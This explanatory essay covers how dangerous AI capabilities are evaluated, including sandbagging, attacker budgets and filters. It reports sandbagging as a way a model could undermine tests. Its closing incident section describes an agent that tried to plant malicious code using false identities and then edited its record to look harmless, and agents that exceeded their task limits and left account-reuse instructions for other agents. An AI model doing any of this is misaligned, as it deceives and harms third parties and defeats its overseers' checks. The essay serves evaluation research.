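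GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest solution to Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a one-hour limit would have given it a score of zero. *RangeFactory* (2026) sets that limit, and allows each model one attempt of up to 300 turns at each simulated network. These limits are reasonable for comparing models on more than 1,000 networks, but the scores can't show what a patient attacker would achieve. All four models in the study also did substantially better when the prompt named the target services and their known flaws.

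### A trend measured under a fixed limit

AISI also tracks how quickly hacking ability is improving. Like METR, it calculates a time horizon, but for its shorter cyber tasks and at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes of an expert's time.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 in a year and the second by 5.9. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

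AISI could not tell whether the two models had started a faster trend, because its test had too few tasks that were hard enough for them. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. The older trend is better supported, since leaving out any one model still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's results for software tasks imply a similar 4.2 months.

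AISI keeps the low token limit because without it the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. The limit makes models comparable, but it probably understates both their level of capability and their rate of progress, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. A government can use the trend to plan how soon it needs better defences, but a company deciding whether to release a particular model needs a test with a much larger token budget.

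An assessment can also go out of date without a new release. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. The earlier version had never completed Cooling Tower. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence by itself that the newer version is more capable, since two equally capable versions would produce a rise at least that large almost one time in five.

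### What could an attacker add by training?

Someone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, so a test of the released version may miss much of the risk. Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure this risk by having researchers fine-tune the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

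The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with harmful requests, which reduced refusals to almost zero without damaging the model's general ability. They then trained one version on biology problems with a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles with a command line and a browser.

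In biology, the training made a large difference on some tests. One test requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It also scored below OpenAI's o3 on three of the four in-house biology tests and one point above it on the fourth. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the fine-tuned model and o3 were about equal on average.

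Training hardly improved the model's hacking. The released model already complied with hacking requests, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing rarely helped. Without hints, neither the released model nor the trained one could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early.

Wallace and colleagues also extrapolated from their results that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts in private, but hundreds of failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

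According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety advisory group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the "High" risk level in either field. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Assembling the training data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have, which makes the test stricter for that threat.

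The result is good evidence about what an attacker could have done with the methods of mid-2025, but weaker evidence about what attackers could do later. Wallace and colleagues used a small training set and a simple scaffold, and they acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's full ability. A better scaffold might also reduce the model's poor time management.

### When does a test result limit the risk?

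A successful attack in a test gives only a lower bound on a model's capability, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes. To call a model safe, a developer needs an upper bound, which the test can provide only with further assumptions.

Redwood Research's analysis of capability elicitation sets out these assumptions. A developer chooses a measure of harm, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways in) that a model adds to the company's code. The developer then builds a test task that resembles the harmful one, gets the best performance it can from the model, and uses the result to estimate the most harm the model could do in service. The estimate has to cover both what a malicious user might get out of the model and what the model might do in service that it never did in the test.

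For malicious users, the main premise is that the testers are at least as capable as the people they stand in for. A developer can check this by comparing the two groups' numbers, skills and resources. A hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber the terrorists who act alone, and each contractor is probably more skilled. It would be much harder to show that the testers are as capable as a government's hackers.

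This reasoning also assumes that conditions stay the same after the test, but new scaffolds and training methods can make an old model more dangerous. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the test as methods improve and respond if the results get worse. A developer that publishes the weights would need testers who could stand in for every AI researcher who might work on the model later. No developer has such a team, so the gpt-oss result can't be a permanent limit.

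The model's own behaviour is harder to bound. Suppose the developer prompts a version trained to follow every instruction, and it performs badly at a dangerous task. Three premises would justify treating the poor score as close to its real ability:

1. The developer has identified the ways in which the model might underperform. It might be sandbagging, reluctant to cause harm, or imitating how well a person would do.
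2. Training the model to follow every instruction has removed most of these habits.
3. The model is unlikely to have any that remain.

A developer can easily leave something off the list. Training that includes harmful requests can remove a general reluctance to cause harm, because those requests will trigger the reluctance. But a model might sandbag only on the few tests that matter most, and then the training would never correct the sandbagging.

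The developer would then have to argue that sandbagging is unlikely. It could show that the model can't work out how to sandbag, that its scores follow the trend of earlier models, or that it succeeds at easy tasks and fails at hard ones. Matching the trend is weak evidence when progress is irregular. If a model as capable as Mythos Preview had held its scores down to AISI's February trend, its results would have looked normal.

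Fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task relies on different premises. A model that would underperform in the test must also underperform during training, the training must penalise that underperformance, and the penalty must be strong enough to remove it.

The developer may not train on the task that the model sandbags on. Suppose the developer has ten dangerous tasks, uses five for training and five for testing, and the model sandbags only on colluding with other models. If the tasks are split at random, there is a 50% chance that collusion won't be in the training set. A model may also recognise that someone else wrote the demonstrations. It could learn to copy them during training and still do badly when it writes its own answers in the test. One remedy is to mix the model's own text with human text at irregular points, so that the model can't predict which will come next.

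Training penalises underperformance only if someone can recognise it or demonstrate something better. People have an advantage because they can spend a week judging an action that took an agent five minutes. But an agent's best strategy may not resemble a human one, so training it to copy the human approach could make it perform worse. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did.

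Even a good penalty may not stop a model from sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Demonstrations are expensive, and a handful may be too few. If a model sandbags on only one training task in 1,000, correcting this raises its average success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, so training only weakly discourages it. If a model avoids its best strategies during reinforcement learning, supervisors can suggest one and check that the model attempts it competently.

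Developers can test these premises on models built to hide an ability, such as password-locked models, but only when they already know how large the hidden ability is. They can therefore argue more strongly for an upper bound on what malicious users could do with a model than for one on what the model might do by itself. They can estimate an attacker's staff and money, but they have no comparable way to check for an ability that nobody has seen.

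### How much effort is enough?

One objection to maximum effort is that it makes every model look dangerous, so the results can't help anyone decide which models to release. Enough attempts will produce almost any short output, enough training can teach a model things it didn't know, and expert testers can end up doing the hard part of the task themselves.

METR (2024) designed its example protocol not to be overly conservative. According to PulseAugur's *METR releases guidelines for eliciting AI model capabilities and risks*, a machine-written summary, testers following METR's elicitation guidelines start with basic methods, look at why the model fails, and then work on the failures that seem fixable. A refusal or a badly formatted command might count as fixable. But METR warns that testers will overestimate a model if they dismiss real failures as spurious.

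The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the elicitation requirements in an appendix to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code must use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must also match the abilities of likely attackers and the way people will use the model. Possible measures include more computation, better scaffolds and fine-tuning. By November 2025, developers had reported using flexible token limits in some hacking tests and counting the best of five attempts in some tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

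Signing the code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law. The rules took effect in August 2025 and enforcement starts in August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The requirement to match likely attackers answers the objection in principle, because no real attacker has unlimited resources. A developer still has to decide which attackers are likely and what resources they have.

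A tester with the same total budget as an attacker can still underestimate the risk, because the tester spreads the money over many tasks while the attacker can spend it all on one. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an average run cost about $10. A tester who gives a model ten attempts at each of 100 tasks spends about $10,000. An attacker with the same money can make 1,000 attempts on a single target. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the tester has a 95% chance of seeing all ten attempts at that task fail, while the attacker has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

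An attacker would also choose how long each attempt should last. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a million tokens cost $1 and every attempt uses its full budget:

| Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | $100 |
| 5 million | 20% | $25 |
| 20 million | 40% | $50 |

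Very short attempts almost always fail, while very long ones waste money on runs that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular found this pattern and suggest choosing the test budget with the lowest cost per success. That budget is a good estimate of what an attacker with many possible targets would spend, but a poor guide to an attacker who wants one difficult target, because it may be too small to succeed against that target.

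An attacker's skill and access also affect the risk. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) tested how an attacker could best divide a small computing budget between improving an agent beforehand and running it for longer. Even a small budget significantly improved the agent, especially when the attacker could start afresh after a failed attempt that left no trace. Repeatedly refining the prompt worked better than drawing more samples. A tester who only adds attempts may therefore underestimate an attacker who uses the same amount of computing more skilfully.

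The same study recommends that testers show further effort no longer raises the score. This is sensible when the score levels off, but models were still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens. The only natural stopping point is then the attacker's budget. Even a small budget allows a long run, because 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A run with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download, cost $1.19, although that model didn't get as far.

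One can also answer the objection by asking how much a model adds to what attackers already have. Wallace and colleagues found that on most biology tests, some other downloadable model already scored about as well as the released gpt-oss. They emphasized this comparison because nobody can recall published weights. However, they did not fine-tune the other models, so they underestimated what attackers could already get from them and overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

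Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that looking only at the risk each release adds can miss a series of very small increases that together reach a dangerous level. If every new model raised an attacker's chance of success by 3 percentage points, no single release would look important, but ten would raise it by 30. A developer therefore also needs to compare the total risk with a fixed threshold.

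The most useful comparison may be with models that attackers will soon have. AISI found that the best downloadable models in mid-2026 were four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking. It made no special effort at elicitation and thinks it slightly underestimated the downloadable models, so the real gap may be smaller. A closed model's score with its safeguards off therefore roughly forecasts what attackers could do with a downloadable model within a year, which makes the score relevant to a risk assessment even if the public version blocks the same requests.

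### Failed or blocked?

Many companies run filters that stop a model's dangerous answers before they reach the user. An outside tester who can't switch the filters off may be unable to tell whether the model failed a task or a filter blocked its answer. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 tasks and fails 30, and a filter blocks its answers to the other 40. The model's real success rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Leaving out the blocked tasks would give 50%, but this is a fair estimate only if the blocked tasks were as difficult as the rest, and filters are likely to block the most dangerous ones. If the filter doesn't show when it has blocked an answer, the tester can't rule out a rate of 100%, because all 70 unsolved tasks might have been blocked.

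Filters distort results on long tasks more than on short ones. If a filter has a 2% chance of ending the run at each step of a 32-step attack, it will end 48% of runs by a model that could otherwise complete every step. The tester may wrongly conclude that the model fails to stay on task in long attacks.

Testers can sometimes get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but answered after a few more attempts. For closed models, testers usually need the developer's help. OpenAI and Anthropic have let AISI test some models with their cyber filters off, but outside testers often have limited access, information and time. A developer that tests the model and its filters separately can learn whether the model is dangerous and whether the filters work. A single test of the public product can't separate the two, so a low score may last only until someone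 finds a way past the filter.

### When a test reaches real people

Giving an agent everything a real attacker would have can make the test dangerous. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It switched off the developers' filters and let the agents use the internet so they could download tools as an attacker would. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations.

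In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It created false identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. Its investigation found no resulting harm.

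Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, and the tenth was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These numbers don't give a reliable rate of misbehaviour for either model, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them.

The challenge was also unusually likely to provoke this behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it could succeed only by going beyond the task. But agents also broke the limits in runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. Nobody had instructed them either to deceive people or not to. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. The capability test produced evidence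 about propensity, but its conditions were too unusual to show how often ordinary users would see the behaviour.

Other testers had similar accidents. OpenAI reports that Irregular meant to run one set of hacking tests offline, but a configuration error gave the models internet access. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the common failure was a lack of monitoring. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice", but said purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

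AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, says AISI could now resume most testing. It had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced monitoring during each run and changed how it designs its tests. In simulations, where agents can't reach real people, AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra attempted this kind of attack on software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models.

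The new controls may lower some scores, because an agent on a restricted network might fail for lack of a tool that a real attacker's agent could find online and download. AISI can reduce this problem by supplying the tools an attacker would be likely to use, but it would have to guess which ones a capable agent would have looked for.
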